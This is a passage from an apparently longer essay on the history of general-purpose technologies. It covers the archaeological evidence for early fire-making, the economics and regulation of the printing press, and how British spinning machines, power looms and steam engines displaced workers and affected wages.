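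However, owls had eaten the animals, and the bones probably burned when coughed-up owl pellets covering the cave floor caught fire. Marin-Monfort and colleagues found no evidence of cooking at Wonderwerk. They think people there took fire from natural blazes and kept it until it went out. The record of food is much clearer at Gesher Benot Ya'aqov in Israel. People there repeatedly built fires about 790,000 years ago and left charred food plants and fish, as the palaeoanthropologist Hawks describes in *Sparking ancient fires*. Wrangham dates cooking by *Homo erectus* a million years earlier, to 1.8 million years ago. The gap does not refute him, because ash and charcoal easily blow or wash away, but cooking at that date is still an inference from skeletons.

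### Two pieces of pyrite at Barnham

People could have used wildfires long before they learned to light fires themselves. In December 2025 a team led by Nick Ashton and Rob Davis of the British Museum reported in *Nature* that people were lighting fires about 400,000 years ago at Barnham, in eastern England. The team found a patch of reddened clay, four flint handaxes shattered by heat and two small fragments of pyrite, an iron mineral that gives off sparks when struck with flint.

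They had found heat-cracked flint there years earlier but could not tell whether people or lightning had started the fire. In 2021 Ashton noticed the red clay, and the team spent four years testing it. Soil can turn red without fire when the iron in it oxidises, so Sally Hoare and her colleagues studied the clay's microscopic structure, its magnetism, and chemicals of a kind that burning wood leaves behind. The University of Liverpool's *Research shows humans making fire 350,000 years earlier than thought* (2025) reports temperatures above 700°C and repeated burning in the same place. Zimmer (2025) writes in *The New York Times* that the team found none of the traces a wildfire would have left farther away. Lightning is very unlikely to have burned a band of soil only two feet wide again and again over decades.

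These tests strongly suggest a campfire, but people could have lit it with embers from a wildfire. The claim that they could start a fire themselves depends on the pyrite. In *This could be the oldest evidence of fire-making* (Metcalfe, 2025), Ashton says that in 36 years of fieldwork in the area, his team had never found pyrite anywhere else. Local deposits lie hundreds of yards underground, while the fragments were a few feet down. The nearest known surface source is about 40 miles away, so the team infers that people brought the pyrite with them.

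The pyrite is weaker evidence than the burnt clay. Hawks notes that only one of the two pieces came from the same level as the hearth, while the other was found on the surface. Both have since turned into other iron minerals, and researchers recognise them as pyrite by their shape. According to Scientific American's *Ancient humans were making fire 350,000 years earlier than scientists realized*, the team also found no scars from striking sparks on the flint or pyrite. Wil Roebroeks, an archaeologist at Leiden University who studies early fire, praised the analysis but told Metcalfe that the researchers "seem to be stretching the evidence". Several other outside specialists, including some who usually distrust such claims, found it convincing.

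The evidence for the previous record for fire-making, about 50,000 years ago in France, is wear on Neanderthal handaxes. Sorensen, Claud and Soressi (2018), in *Neandertal fire-making technology inferred from microwear analysis*, found that the wear resembled the marks of striking pyrite, but found no pyrite on the handaxes. At the older site, pyrite was found without such marks. *Use it or lose it* criticised the 2018 study for not properly testing other causes of the wear, and for having the comparison marks made by someone who knew what they were supposed to look like.

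Archaeologists also disagree about how common the skill was. Dennis Sandgathe of Simon Fraser University accepts that people made fire at Barnham but thinks that scattered groups discovered and forgot the technique many times, because no other site of that age has produced pyrite. Ashton expects more examples to turn up. Pyrite crumbles in humid air, so its absence elsewhere is weaker evidence than the absence of flint would be, but one site is not enough to show that the practice was widespread.

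The burnt clay, cracked flint and pyrite at Barnham do not show what people ate, so they cannot date the beginning of cooking either. People at Gesher Benot Ya'aqov had food at their fires nearly 400,000 years earlier, whether or not they could light them. Hawks notes that societies that rely on fire mostly keep it going from old coals and carry embers to new camps, so striking a spark is a backup. Making fire also let people decide when and where to start one, even if the last fire had gone out and no lightning had struck for months.

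### What fire let people do

Cooking substituted for some of the body's work of chewing and digesting food. Most other uses of fire extended what people could do, because people still made the tools and held the conversations themselves.

Firelight let early humans stay active after dark. Flint waste lies around the hearths at Barnham, and researchers quoted in Davis's *Earliest fire-making dating back 400,000 years unearthed in Suffolk, England* suggest that people sat there at night making tools and teaching children to make them. This is a reasonable guess. The Ju/'hoansi of the Kalahari, who until recently lived by hunting and gathering, often spend evenings around a fire telling stories and gossiping. Fire also gave warmth and protection from predators, which helped people survive winters in places such as Britain.

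Fire could also change materials in ways that hands could not:

- Slow heating makes some kinds of stone easier to flake into sharp, regular tools. *Burn Selection*, a 2026 review of fire injuries in human evolution, places this technique between about 174,000 and 72,000 years ago.
- Tree bark heated with little air gives off a sticky tar. People used it to fix stone points to wooden shafts, which turned two simple objects into a much better spear.
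- Clay loses the water bound into its minerals when it is fired and cannot turn back into mud. The resulting pots could hold liquids and stand over a flame, so pottery also improved cooking.
- Some ores release their metal when they are heated with charcoal. Smelting, which people developed within the last 10,000 years, required hotter and better-controlled fires than cooking did.

Each of these materials made further inventions possible. Making them required potters and smiths to judge the heat of a fire by eye, a skill that was valuable because few people had it. According to *Burn Selection*, the lifetime risk of burns rose as fire technologies became more sophisticated.

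### Rules on burning

Once someone has lit a fire, it can spread without further direction. Burning material heats nearby fuel until it gives off flammable gas, which ignites and heats the fuel beyond it. Fuel, air, wind and slope determine where the fire spreads, and it has no goal. A fire from one household's hearth can therefore burn down a whole street, which gave towns a reason to regulate fire even though every household needed it.

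Medieval towns rang an evening bell to tell people to cover their fires, and the word "curfew" comes from the French for "cover fire" (*couvre-feu*). London banned new thatched roofs after a fire in 1212. The Great Fire of 1666 destroyed about 13,200 houses there, and an Act of Parliament the next year required builders to use brick or stone for outside walls. Boston banned wooden chimneys and thatch in 1631. These rules still allowed fires at home and mostly governed the building materials around them, so that a fire that escaped would have less to burn.

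Indigenous peoples applied a similar idea to whole landscapes by lighting small fires. Aboriginal Australians have burned vegetation for thousands of years to help with hunting, encourage useful plants and clear dry fuel that could feed a larger fire. In 1969 the archaeologist Rhys Jones named the practice "fire-stick farming". Custom governed who could burn a piece of land and in which season. In northern California the Karuk and Yurok burned the undergrowth to get straight hazel shoots for baskets and to protect their acorn harvest. Colonial governments often treated such burning as vandalism. An 1850 California law governing Indians made it an offence to set the prairie on fire.

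In August 1910 fires burned about three million acres of the northern Rocky Mountains, mostly in two days, and killed at least 85 people. The US Forest Service, then five years old, decided it had to put out every forest fire. Some ranchers and timber owners in California argued for regular light burning instead, which foresters mocked as "Paiute forestry", after a Native American people. In 1935 the Forest Service set a national target of controlling each fire by 10 a.m. the day after it was reported.

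For several decades the policy seemed to work, and the area burned each year fell steeply. But many dry pine forests in the West had burned every few years or decades, in low fires that cleared the ground and left the big trees alive. Without those fires, young trees and dead wood built up. Flames could then climb into the treetops and kill trees that had survived many earlier fires. Firefighters also put out fires most easily in mild weather, so a larger share of the burning happened on hot, windy days when nobody could stop it.

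Suppression is only one cause of today's severe fires. A warmer climate has dried the fuel, and more people have built houses among the trees. Some high mountain forests have always burned fiercely at intervals of a century or more, so suppression changed them less. In the dry pine forests, it clearly made later fires worse.

The National Park Service began to let some natural fires burn in 1968, and the Forest Service dropped its ten o'clock rule in 1978. Both agencies now also light fires deliberately to reduce fuel. Indigenous burners have regained some of their authority. A California law passed in 2021 exempts them and other trained burners from paying to fight a fire that escapes, if they followed the state's conditions and were not grossly negligent.

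## The printing press

Printing took over the copying of words and pictures, a narrower task than fire's. Although it has few other uses, Bekar and colleagues count it as a general-purpose technology under their wider definition because so much of the economy came to depend on it. Chinese printers were carving whole pages into wooden blocks by the ninth century, and Korean printers were using movable metal type by 1377. Johannes Gutenberg developed the European method in Mainz, Germany, around 1450. Dondi (2020), in *The 15cBOOKTRADE Project and the Study of Incunabula as Historical Sources*, counts 261 places in Europe where someone had tried printing by 1500.

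### Why the first copy stayed expensive

The method that spread from Mainz had four steps:

1. **Casting type.** A craftsman cut a letter in reverse on the end of a steel punch and hammered it into softer copper. The dent fitted into an adjustable hand mould. A founder filled the mould with molten metal, which set almost at once, and could cast the same letter thousands of times.
2. **Setting.** A compositor picked letters from a case one by one, arranged them into lines and pages, and locked the pages into a frame. Someone checked a trial sheet for mistakes.
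3. **Inking.** A pressman dabbed the type with leather pads. He used a sticky, oil-based ink, because the watery ink that scribes used would not cling to metal.
4. **Pressing.** A second pressman laid damp paper over the type, slid it under a flat plate and pulled a bar that screwed the plate down. Once the two men had printed enough sheets, workers cleaned the type and sorted it for the next pages.

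Type had to be hard and keep its shape as it cooled, so printers cast it from a mixture of lead, tin and antimony, and kept the proportions secret. *Information Technology and Economic Change* (Dittmar 2011) dates the first known published instructions for casting type to 1540. Gutenberg may not have perfected the method himself. The paper cites a computer analysis that found hundreds of versions of each letter in a papal document Gutenberg printed in 1456, which suggests that he was still casting only a few letters at a time.

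A compositor took as long to set a page for one copy as for a thousand. Suppose setting and correcting a book cost 100 florins, and paper and presswork added 0.1 florins per copy. Each copy would cost 100.1 florins in a run of one, 1.1 in a run of 100 and 0.2 in a run of 1,000. A scribe saved no time by making more copies, because each took as long as the first. At 3,000 words a day, a rate Our World in Data takes from the economic historian Gregory Clark, a scribe needed 100 days for each copy of a 300,000-word book.

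In 1483 the press at the convent of San Jacopo di Ripoli in Florence printed 1,025 copies of a Latin translation of Plato. According to the historian Elizabeth Eisenstein, it charged three florins per section for the whole run, while a scribe might have charged one florin per section for a single copy. Printing was therefore about 340 times cheaper per copy. Readers saw a much smaller saving, because they also paid for paper, binding, transport and unsold copies.

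Printers risked money on books that might not sell, whereas scribes mostly worked to order. Dittmar estimates that equipping a shop cost four to ten years of a craftsman's wages, and a printer also had to buy the paper for a whole edition before selling any of it. Eric White's *A Census of Print Runs for Fifteenth-Century Books* gathers records of more than 250 editions. In 1472 Sweynheym and Pannartz, two early printers at Rome, asked the Pope for money. They listed 37 editions, nearly all of 275 copies, while unsold books piled up on their premises. A printer in Valencia underestimated demand for a popular romance. He contracted to print 400 copies in 1489 and raised the number to 715 seven weeks later.

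### Books and prices

*Charting the “Rise of the West”* (Buringh and Van Zanden, 2009) estimated how many books Western Europe produced over thirteen centuries. Reason's *How Printing Presses Ignited the First Information Revolution* (2025) gives its totals as about 5.9 million manuscripts from the sixth century through the fourteenth and almost 5 million more books in the fifteenth, as professional copyists multiplied. Demand for books was therefore already rising fast when printing arrived. By the same estimates, presses produced over 12 million books between 1454 and 1500. They produced another 3 million in 1550 alone, more than all the manuscripts of the fourteenth century.

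All these totals are rough because nobody counted books at the time. Historians estimate printed output by multiplying the number of known editions by a typical print run. White found that fifteenth-century estimates made this way range from eight million to more than twenty million. Dondi multiplies 28,500 surviving editions by 500 copies to get over 14 million. Buringh and Van Zanden assumed that the average run rose from 100 to 500 and made no allowance for lost editions, so AI Impacts' *Historic trends in book production* treats their printed totals as a lower bound. Their manuscript totals depend on much larger corrections to a sample of surviving manuscripts. But even eight million printed items in half a century would exceed Buringh and Van Zanden's figure for a whole century of copying by hand.

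Dittmar reports that the real price of books in the Netherlands fell by two-thirds between 1450 and 1500, and had halved again by 1800. English book prices fell by about three-quarters between 1450 and 1530, although Clark found only 32 prices from before 1450, for manuscripts of varying size and quality.

### Scribes and the new trades

Printing substituted for scribes in copying books, and a few scribes objected. Filippo de Strata, a friar and scribe in Venice, urged the doge in the 1470s to drive the printers out. The city instead became Europe's largest centre of printing, with about 250 shops in the last thirty years of the century.

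The historian Uwe Neddermeyer argued in 1997 that scribes did not riot over printing partly because students, priests and monks had done much of the copying for their own use and could now buy printed texts instead. Professional scribes had more to lose, but some moved into printing. Peter Schöffer was copying manuscripts in Paris in 1449, then worked with Gutenberg and later ran one of the most successful presses in Mainz.

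Other scribes kept the work of writing contracts, letters and court records, which were too expensive to set in type when only one or two copies were needed. Demand for these documents rose as trade and government grew. In 1522 Ludovico degli Arrighi, a scribe at the papal court, published a printed manual that taught readers to write in his elegant hand, and he later became a printer. Scribes' ability to produce long, plain books quickly and accurately lost most of its value.

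Printing also created new tasks. Punch-cutters, type-founders, compositors and pressmen did work that had hardly existed in Europe before. Correctors checked proofs against the manuscript, and publishers raised money and judged what would sell. At first very few people had these skills. Nearly all the printers who set up presses before 1500 were Germans, and most had apprenticed in Mainz or learned from someone who had. Dittmar also found that skilled workers' pay rose relative to unskilled workers' pay after presses arrived, though the wage records cover only a few cities.

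### What readers could do with cheap books

Printing extended what readers could do, since they still had to read and learn for themselves. Thomas Platter, who wandered penniless across Europe before starting school at 18, remembered lectures in the early 1500s where nobody had a printed book, so the teacher had to dictate the text before he could explain it. Platter later worked as a rope-maker to pay for books, taught himself Greek and Hebrew, and became a wealthy schoolmaster and printer.

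Cheap books were especially useful for teaching practical arts. The first known printed mathematics book, the Treviso Arithmetic of 1478, was for young men going into trade. Hundreds of similar manuals followed, with exercises on currency conversion, interest and the division of profits. The first published description of double-entry bookkeeping appeared in 1494. Some manuals also contained tables of interest and tariffs, which replaced a little of the merchant's own arithmetic and which one historian compared to a pocket calculator. Printing probably did less to spread industrial techniques, which still travelled mainly with skilled workers.

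Printing changed record-keeping too. Dondi counts 4,480 surviving editions of legal works from before 1501, nearly as many as the 4,928 on theology. The monastery of Montserrat in Catalonia hired a printer in 1499 and 1500 to make 7,291 books, and its accounts also list about 189,000 indulgences, certificates that promised remission of punishment for sins. Such certificates typically left a space for the buyer's name, so a clerk only had to fill in a form.

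The growth in literacy is harder to measure. Buringh and Van Zanden think that lower prices and wider literacy both raised book production after 1450. According to Baselight, a website that hosts their data, they inferred literacy from book purchases and prices by assuming how strongly demand responds to price. Their literacy figures are therefore not independent evidence that printing increased literacy.

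### Did printing make cities grow?

If printing spread commercial skills, cities with presses should have prospered. Incomes are unknown for most cities of the time, so Dittmar measured prosperity by population. More people died in early modern cities than were born there, so a city grew only if it attracted migrants, usually with better wages and opportunities.

He identified 205 cities that had a press by 1500 and compared their growth over the next century with that of other cities. The cities with presses grew by about 20 percentage points more. The gap stayed about the same when he controlled for size, universities, capital status, access to water and the security of property. These cities had not grown significantly faster than the others between 1400 and 1500.

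Printers might still have picked cities that were about to boom for other reasons, so Dittmar estimated the effect of printing using only the part of adoption predicted by a city's distance from Mainz. Autor and colleagues later used old breakthrough patents in a similar way. Printers carried the secret outwards from Mainz, so nearby cities were more likely to get a press early. Distance from Mainz had no significant connection with a city's growth before Gutenberg, or with its size in 1500, but closer cities grew faster afterwards. This method raised the estimated advantage to 78 percentage points. Dittmar found no significant effect when he used distance from Amsterdam, London, Paris, Venice or Wittenberg instead.

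Together, his estimates imply that printing accounted for between 18% and 68% of European city growth in the sixteenth century. The upper figure is very uncertain because the 95% confidence interval around the 78-point estimate runs from about 1 point to more than 200. The advantage was also concentrated in seaports. Among inland cities it was about 10 points and could have been zero. This pattern fits his explanation, since ports had the most use for merchants' manuals, but the very large estimate for ports depends on only 16 that had early presses, which is weak evidence for a claim about Europe.

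Dondi is harsher, saying that economic historians, including Dittmar, have poor data and "build on sand". Her criticism is partly fair for estimates of how many copies circulated. It matters less for Dittmar's main comparison, which depends on whether a city had a press by 1500. He took most of those locations from the same catalogue of surviving editions that Dondi uses. A bigger concern is that his population figures are available only once a century.

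Economists had found no sign of printing in national productivity figures. Books were a tiny part of the economy, so even a steep fall in their price hardly moved the total. Dittmar was looking for gains in other trades, and those gains stayed near the presses. Books were heavy and easily damaged by damp. Sending 21 of them from Lyon to Medina del Campo in Spain cost as much as a skilled craftsman earned in 30 days, so printers often reprinted a text locally instead of shipping it. Printers' workshops also brought scholars, merchants and mechanics together. A national average combines the few cities that had these advantages with the many that did not, and with the countryside, where most people lived. Religious wars, which printed propaganda helped to inflame, may also have cancelled some of the gains.

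### Eisenstein and Johns on whether print could be trusted

In *The Printing Press as an Agent of Change* (1979), Eisenstein made a larger claim than Dittmar's, arguing that print changed knowledge itself by putting it in a fixed form. Scribes copied earlier errors and added their own, so no two manuscripts agreed. A printed edition gave hundreds of readers the same words, diagrams and page numbers. They could discuss a passage by letter and send the printer corrections for the next edition. Printing many copies also protected a text, because a fire or flood rarely destroyed them all.

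Astronomy was one of her main examples. In 1563 the sixteen-year-old Tycho Brahe watched Jupiter and Saturn pass close to each other and checked the date against printed tables. Tables based on Ptolemy were off by about a month, and those based on Copernicus by days. An earlier astronomer might have travelled for years to see both sets, and would still have wondered whether a scribe had miscopied the numbers.

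Adrian Johns replied in *The Nature of the Book* (1998) that print had no such fixity of its own. Printers corrected pages in the middle of a run and bound old and new sheets together, so copies of one edition differed. Rivals pirated popular books and added errors. A reader in 1600 could not assume that a book contained what its author had written, or even that the named author had written it. Johns argued that people gradually made print reliable through printers' reputations, the rules of their trade and institutions such as the Royal Society. He too used Tycho as evidence, noting that Tycho set up his own press and paper mill on his island and chose who received his books, because he did not want to depend on ordinary printers.

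Printing could multiply a text that its author rejected. In 1712, Isaac Newton and Edmond Halley published the star catalogue of John Flamsteed, England's first Astronomer Royal, against his wishes and in a form he considered corrupt. Flamsteed later obtained 300 of the 400 copies and burned most of their contents.

Eisenstein and Johns disagree less than their quarrel suggests. Johns showed that printing did not make a text trustworthy, but manuscripts had most of the same faults, which were harder to describe and correct without a large run of nearly identical copies. In 1631 the king's printers in London left the word "not" out of the commandment against adultery. Because the same mistake appeared in about a thousand Bibles, the authorities could identify the edition, recall it and fine the printers. Dondi criticises Eisenstein for relying on second-hand evidence when hundreds of thousands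 of early books survive. Many carry owners' notes, which should show more directly how far readers trusted and corrected them.

### Privileges, licences and the Statute of Anne

During printing's first fifty years, European governments and guilds mostly left printers alone. In 1469 Venice gave one printer, John of Speyer, the sole right to print there for five years, but he died within months and the city let the monopoly lapse. Rulers more often granted a privilege, a temporary monopoly on a particular book. Privileges protected printers who had paid for an expensive first copy from rivals, who could reprint the finished book without paying anyone to edit or translate it.

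Licensing, which required printers to get approval before they published, spread as rulers and the Church tried to contain the Reformation. Pamphlets in German had made Martin Luther the first best-selling author. In January 1535, after Protestants put up posters attacking the Mass, Francis I of France banned all printing, but he backed down within weeks. Europe's political divisions also weakened control, because a printer expelled from one state could work in the next and smuggle books back.

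England combined censorship with monopoly. In 1557 the Crown gave a London guild, the Stationers' Company, control over most printing, and in return its members searched for illegal presses. The company kept a register of which member owned the right to each title. The Licensing Act of 1662 limited the number of master printers and confined presses to London, York, Oxford and Cambridge.

In 1695 Parliament let the Licensing Act lapse. Its critics, including the philosopher John Locke, had complained at least as much about the Stationers' monopoly and high prices as about censorship. Printers soon set up in Bristol, Shrewsbury and Exeter, new newspapers appeared within months, and London had a daily paper by 1702. Printers no longer needed permission to print, though the government could still prosecute authors for seditious libel and taxed newspapers from 1712.

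The Stationers had also lost the legal backing for their titles, and they asked Parliament to restore it. The Statute of Anne of 1710 gave them less than they wanted. It gave authors the right to their new books for 14 years, and for another 14 if they were still alive. Books already in print were protected for 21 years. London booksellers argued for decades that they also held a permanent right, until the House of Lords ruled against them in 1774. By then, the rules on who could print and how long someone could own a text had changed a great deal since 1500, though the technology had barely changed.

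### Printing in Ottoman Turkish

Jewish refugees from Spain were printing Hebrew books in Istanbul by 1493, and Armenians and Greeks later had presses there. But nobody printed a book there in Ottoman Turkish, which used Arabic script, until 1729. Ibrahim Müteferrika, a Hungarian-born convert to Islam, printed the first one after the sultan gave him permission in 1727 to print works on subjects other than religion.

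In a 2012 article, the economists Metin Coşgel, Thomas Miceli and Jared Rubin attributed the delay to the threat printing posed to the sultan's legitimacy. A ruler can collect taxes more cheaply if people regard his rule as legitimate. Ottoman sultans got much of their legitimacy from Muslim religious scholars, whose authority came partly from their control of learning. Cheap books would have weakened the scholars and so raised the cost of collecting taxes. Guns posed no such threat, and the Ottomans adopted them quickly. In Europe, they argue, rulers already relied less on the Church by 1450 and had little reason to stop the press. The sultan could allow Turkish printing in the eighteenth century because he had found other sources of support. Frey offers a similar political explanation for why rulers blocked other inventions.

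In a 2017 article, the historian Kathryn Schwartz reported finding no text of the decrees by which Sultan Bayezid II is often said to have banned printing in the 1480s and Selim I to have renewed the ban in 1515. She traced the story to European writers, beginning with the French traveller André Thevet in 1584. A decree of 1588, by contrast, protected European merchants selling books printed in Arabic script.

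Without a ban, weak demand and technical difficulty become more plausible reasons for the delay. Arabic letters change shape according to their position in a word, so a printer needed several hundred different pieces of type, compared with perhaps a hundred for a European printer. This made the first copy even more expensive. Readers valued fine handwriting, and many copyists could supply it. Müteferrika printed 17 works, in runs of about 500 to 1,000 copies. The historian Orlin Sabev found from the estate inventory that roughly a third of the copies were still unsold when Müteferrika died.

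The theory of Coşgel and colleagues does not require a formal ban, since a printer might have expected a refusal and never asked. The exclusion of religious books in 1727 also fits the theory, because those books most directly affected the scholars' authority. But the theory explains why a sultan might refuse permission, and there is little evidence that any Muslim printer asked for it before Müteferrika. After his death the press printed very little until the 1780s, although it still had permission. Turkish printing became a large business only in the nineteenth century, when the state set up its own presses, and new schools and newspapers enlarged the reading public.

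## Textile machinery and steam power in Britain

Around 1770, spinning yarn by hand was probably Britain's largest source of work outside farming. Over the next eighty years, machines took over nearly all of it and most weaving. Economists treat this as the standard case of technology substituting for people, but the machines took over different tasks at different times, and the first ones made weavers better off for a generation.

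### What each machine took over

A spinner drew loose fibres into a thin strand and twisted it into yarn, making one thread at a time on a traditional wheel. A weaver stretched lengthwise threads, the warp, on a loom and passed a crosswise thread, the weft, over and under them.

| Machine | What it took over | What people still did |
|---|---|---|
| Jenny (James Hargreaves, 1760s) | Twisting many threads at once, eight at first and later eighty or more | Turned the wheel and drew out the fibres |
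| Water frame (Richard Arkwright, 1769) | Drawing out the fibres, with rollers turning at different speeds and driven by a water wheel | Fed the machine and joined broken threads |
| Mule (Samuel Crompton, 1779) | Drawing out finer yarn, with rollers and a moving carriage | Moved the carriage, with help from water or steam from the 1790s |
| Power loom (Edmund Cartwright, 1785) | Lifting the warp threads, throwing the shuttle and packing the weft | Refilled shuttles and joined broken threads |

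The spinning jenny extended what a spinner could do, because she still controlled the thread, whereas the water frame substituted for her skill. Cotton spinners also cared about who owned the machines. In 1780 they complained to Parliament that jennies were "in the Hands of the Poor" and the patent machines generally in those of the rich (quoted in Acemoglu and Johnson, *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson*, 2024). A jenny fitted in a cottage, but a water frame needed a mill. Jennies in cottages still competed with women who had only spinning wheels.

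Spinning 100 pounds of cotton by hand took over 50,000 hours of work. Crompton's mule cut this to 2,000 hours in 1780, and power-assisted mules cut it to 300 by about 1795. The hand-spinning figure must be for very fine yarn, since it comes to over 500 hours a pound, while a hand spinner could make a pound of coarse yarn in a few days. The saving on ordinary yarn was smaller but still very large.

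### The end of hand spinning

Spinning was easier to mechanise than weaving. A power loom had to coordinate several jerky movements without snapping the threads, and early ones often stopped. Spinning also offered a bigger saving, because it took several hand spinners to keep one weaver supplied.

The economic historian Benjamin Schneider estimates in *A Historical Episode of Job-Destroying Technology* that about 700,000 people, or 8% of the British population, spun by hand around 1770. Nearly all were women, with some children. They could fit spinning around other work and relied on it in seasons when farms did not need them. Machines replaced them first in cotton and later in wool and flax. By 1851 the new textile factories employed less than 1% of the population, and more than half of those workers were men and boys.

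Nobody collected national unemployment figures, so Schneider compared surveys of local conditions. Around 1770 the writer Arthur Young found work for women widely available, with spinning in more than half of the places he described. In 1834 a royal commission on poor relief heard from 1,563 parishes. Women had little or irregular work in 34% of them and none in 14%. Among the places Schneider matched across both surveys, more than 40% reported spinning around 1770 and none did in the 1830s.

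Women's farm work also changed over those sixty years, so the surveys cannot show how many of the women without work in 1834 would once have spun. But several parishes blamed the loss of spinning without being asked about it, and no other trade had employed so many women at home.

This conflicts with an older view, which Acemoglu and Johnson partly share, that weaving soon absorbed the displaced spinners. Weaving may have done so in Lancashire, the centre of the cotton industry, but it employed too few people to absorb them across Britain. Cotton handloom weavers never numbered more than about 250,000, roughly a third of the number of hand spinners in 1770, and a disproportionate share of them lived in Lancashire. A wool spinner in Suffolk could not easily take up cotton weaving 200 miles away.

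Historians also disagree about why inventors built spinning machines. *The Hand-Loom Weaver and the Power Loom* (Allen, 2017) argues that the growing wool industry had made spinners scarce and raised their pay, so spinning machines became profitable. *Spinning the Industrial Revolution* (Humphries and Schneider, 2019) challenged this with thousands of records of spinners' earnings, and found that their wages were low even compared with those of other working women.

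Allen (2020), in *Spinning their wheels*, replied that the records do not give hours, so a woman with low earnings may have worked part-time. Humphries and Schneider answered that Allen's own estimates assume a "sturdy", hardworking spinner, and that nobody knows how many spinners fitted that description. They added that piece rates, the pay for a given amount of yarn, did not change in a way that could explain the jenny. Hourly wages remain uncertain, but the evidence from piece rates is a good answer to Allen's objection, because anyone deciding whether to buy a jenny would compare the cost of spinning a pound of yarn, however long it took.

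### Handloom weavers from boom to poverty

Spinning machines produced far more cheap yarn than the existing weavers could use, which greatly increased the demand for weavers. Allen puts the number of cotton handloom weavers at 37,000 in 1780, 95,000 in 1792 and 240,000 in 1820. Weaving was easy to learn, required little equipment and could be done at home, so thousands took it up, including former spinners.

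In 1768 a Manchester weaver earned about 70% of a building labourer's wage. By Allen's calculations, weavers earned much more than labourers for about twenty years from the late 1790s. Acemoglu and Johnson date the "golden age" earlier, to 1780–1800, when weavers were said to earn 40 shillings for a four-day week. Then their pay collapsed:

| | Handloom weavers | Weekly pay | Cotton factory workers | Weekly pay |
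|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1806 | 184,000 | 20s | 90,000 | 10s 1d |
| 1820 | 240,000 | 8s 3d | 126,000 | 10s 4d |

After adjusting for prices, Acemoglu and Johnson find that weavers' earnings more than halved between these dates and fell to about a quarter of their golden-age level. According to weavers' testimony to a parliamentary committee in 1835, a week's income had bought 281 pounds of food in 1797–1804, averaged over flour, oatmeal, potatoes and meat, but only 103 pounds in 1818–1825. The weavers were asking for help and so had a reason to exaggerate, but witnesses with no sympathy for them described the same decline.

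The power loom seems unlikely to explain the early part of the collapse in weavers' pay, although Acemoglu and Johnson attribute the collapse mainly to it. Average pay across the cotton industry fell from 200 pence a week in 1806 to 150 in 1815. Factory pay hardly changed, so the fall was in weavers' pay. Allen estimates that power looms wove only about 5% of cotton cloth around 1815, and even in 1820 Britain had only 14,150 of them. The rush of people into an easily learned trade probably caused more of the early fall, along with wartime disruption to exports and the return of soldiers after 1815.

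The power loom then made recovery impossible. In the first decade of the century it was hardly faster than a handloom. By the mid-1820s it was up to seven and a half times as fast, and one boy minding two looms could produce as much as fifteen cottage weavers. In 1830 weavers earned 6s 3d a week, many of them working 14 to 16 hours a day. There were about 100,000 power looms by 1833, and by about 1845 they wove 95% of cotton cloth.

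Allen argues that high wages during the handloom weavers' golden age helped end it. When weavers were expensive, even a mediocre power loom was worth using, so inventors could spend less on improving one before selling it. He makes a similar argument about spinning, but he has better evidence that wages rose in weaving.

There were still more than 200,000 handloom weavers in the early 1830s, even though factories paid better. Many could not find other work, because factories preferred women and children, who cost less and were easier to control, and no other industry nearby was growing fast enough to employ them. Some also hated the idea of working in a mill, where the owner set the hours and the pace. The historian E. P. Thompson described how the whole family had worked around the loom, stopping to eat when they chose and talking or singing as they worked.

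### Steam engines and factory towns

Schneider and Vipond (2023), in *The Past and Future of Work*, distinguish textile machines, which replaced spinners' hands and weavers' arms and legs, from steam engines, which replaced human strength and draught animals. Textile machines did not need steam at first, and Arkwright's mills ran on water power.

Thomas Newcomen's engine of 1712 pumped water out of mines. Steam filled a cylinder beneath a piston, a jet of cold water condensed it, and air pressure pushed the piston down into the partial vacuum. Each stroke cooled the cylinder, and much of the next steam went into reheating it. In 1769 James Watt patented an engine that condensed the steam in a separate vessel, which kept the cylinder hot and saved a great deal of coal. In the 1780s he adapted it to turn a shaft, and cotton mills began to use it.

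A water wheel needed no fuel, but it slowed in a drought and stopped in a hard frost. Good sites were often in remote valleys, where mill owners had to build houses and find workers, and many brought in pauper children from distant parishes. Windmills were even less reliable, and horses tired. Canals could carry coal to a steam engine in a town, where owners could hire local people and be close to merchants and mechanics.

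Steam replaced water power gradually. The historian John Kanefsky estimated that water wheels supplied more than three times as much power as steam engines in Britain in 1800, and about the same amount in 1830. Steam therefore did not start the factory system, but it allowed factories to gather where rivers could not power them. Between 1801 and 1831, Leeds grew from 53,000 people to 123,000, and Bradford from 29,000 to 77,000. Sewers and clean water supplies did not keep up with this growth, and in parts of Manchester 7,095 people shared 33 privies.

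### Did wages stand still?

In 2009 Allen named the decades when British wages lagged behind output "Engels' pause", after Friedrich Engels, who described Manchester's slums in *The Condition of the Working Class in England* (1845). Frey's figures for 1780 to 1840 show this gap between output and wages. The gains in output that did not go to wages went largely to profits.

The size of the gap depends on which records historians use. Acemoglu and Johnson compare several estimates of how much real wages rose between 1770 and 1833:

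- 8% or 13%, depending on the price index, from farm wages weighted by the population of each county. Morgan Kelly and colleagues proposed this measure in 2023.
- 21%, from Charles Feinstein's series for the whole economy.
- 40%, from Gregory Clark's series for the whole economy.

Clark's figure would bring wage growth fairly close to Frey's 46% growth in output per worker and leave little of the pause. Acemoglu and Johnson reject it, mainly because they trust Allen's price index more than Clark's. Like Clark, Kelly and colleagues take a more favourable view of wages than Allen does. They find that farm wages rose in the industrial north relative to the south, which suggests that factories raised pay in the surrounding countryside. In 2019, Jane Humphries and Jacob Weisdorf questioned the pause by studying men hired by the year instead of by the day, and found that their incomes kept closer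 to output. Much of this may reflect more days worked per year rather than higher daily pay.

Most of the estimates still imply that wages lagged, and there is wide agreement that they rose steadily from the mid- or late 1830s. It is less clear that machines caused the lag. War and bad harvests made food expensive, and the population was growing faster than ever before. Cotton made up only 7–8% of the economy in 1811–13, so poverty among weavers could not by itself have held down wages everywhere. But wage series based on men's pay leave out most of what families lost when hand spinning disappeared.

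### Why Ricardo changed his mind

David Ricardo, one of the founders of modern economics, told the House of Commons in 1819 that machinery did not reduce the demand for labour. He assumed that if a machine displaced stocking-makers, their employer's money would go into making something else, and that everyone would gain from cheaper stockings. In 1821 he added a chapter on machinery to the third edition of *On the Principles of Political Economy and Taxation*, in which he admitted that he had been wrong and that machines could be "very injurious" to workers.

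He gave the example of a capitalist with £20,000, of which £7,000 is invested in buildings and tools and £13,000 pays the workers. Each year the workers produce food and other necessities worth £15,000, which replaces the £13,000 and leaves £2,000 in profit.

One year the capitalist has half the workers build a machine worth £7,500, while the rest produce necessities worth £7,500. He spends his usual £2,000 on himself, which leaves £5,500 for wages. His capital is still worth £20,000, but much more of it is now machinery, so the next year he can employ only about 42% as many workers as before. With the machine, they need to produce only £7,500 worth of goods to replace their wages and give him the same £2,000. Total output has halved, but he has lost nothing.

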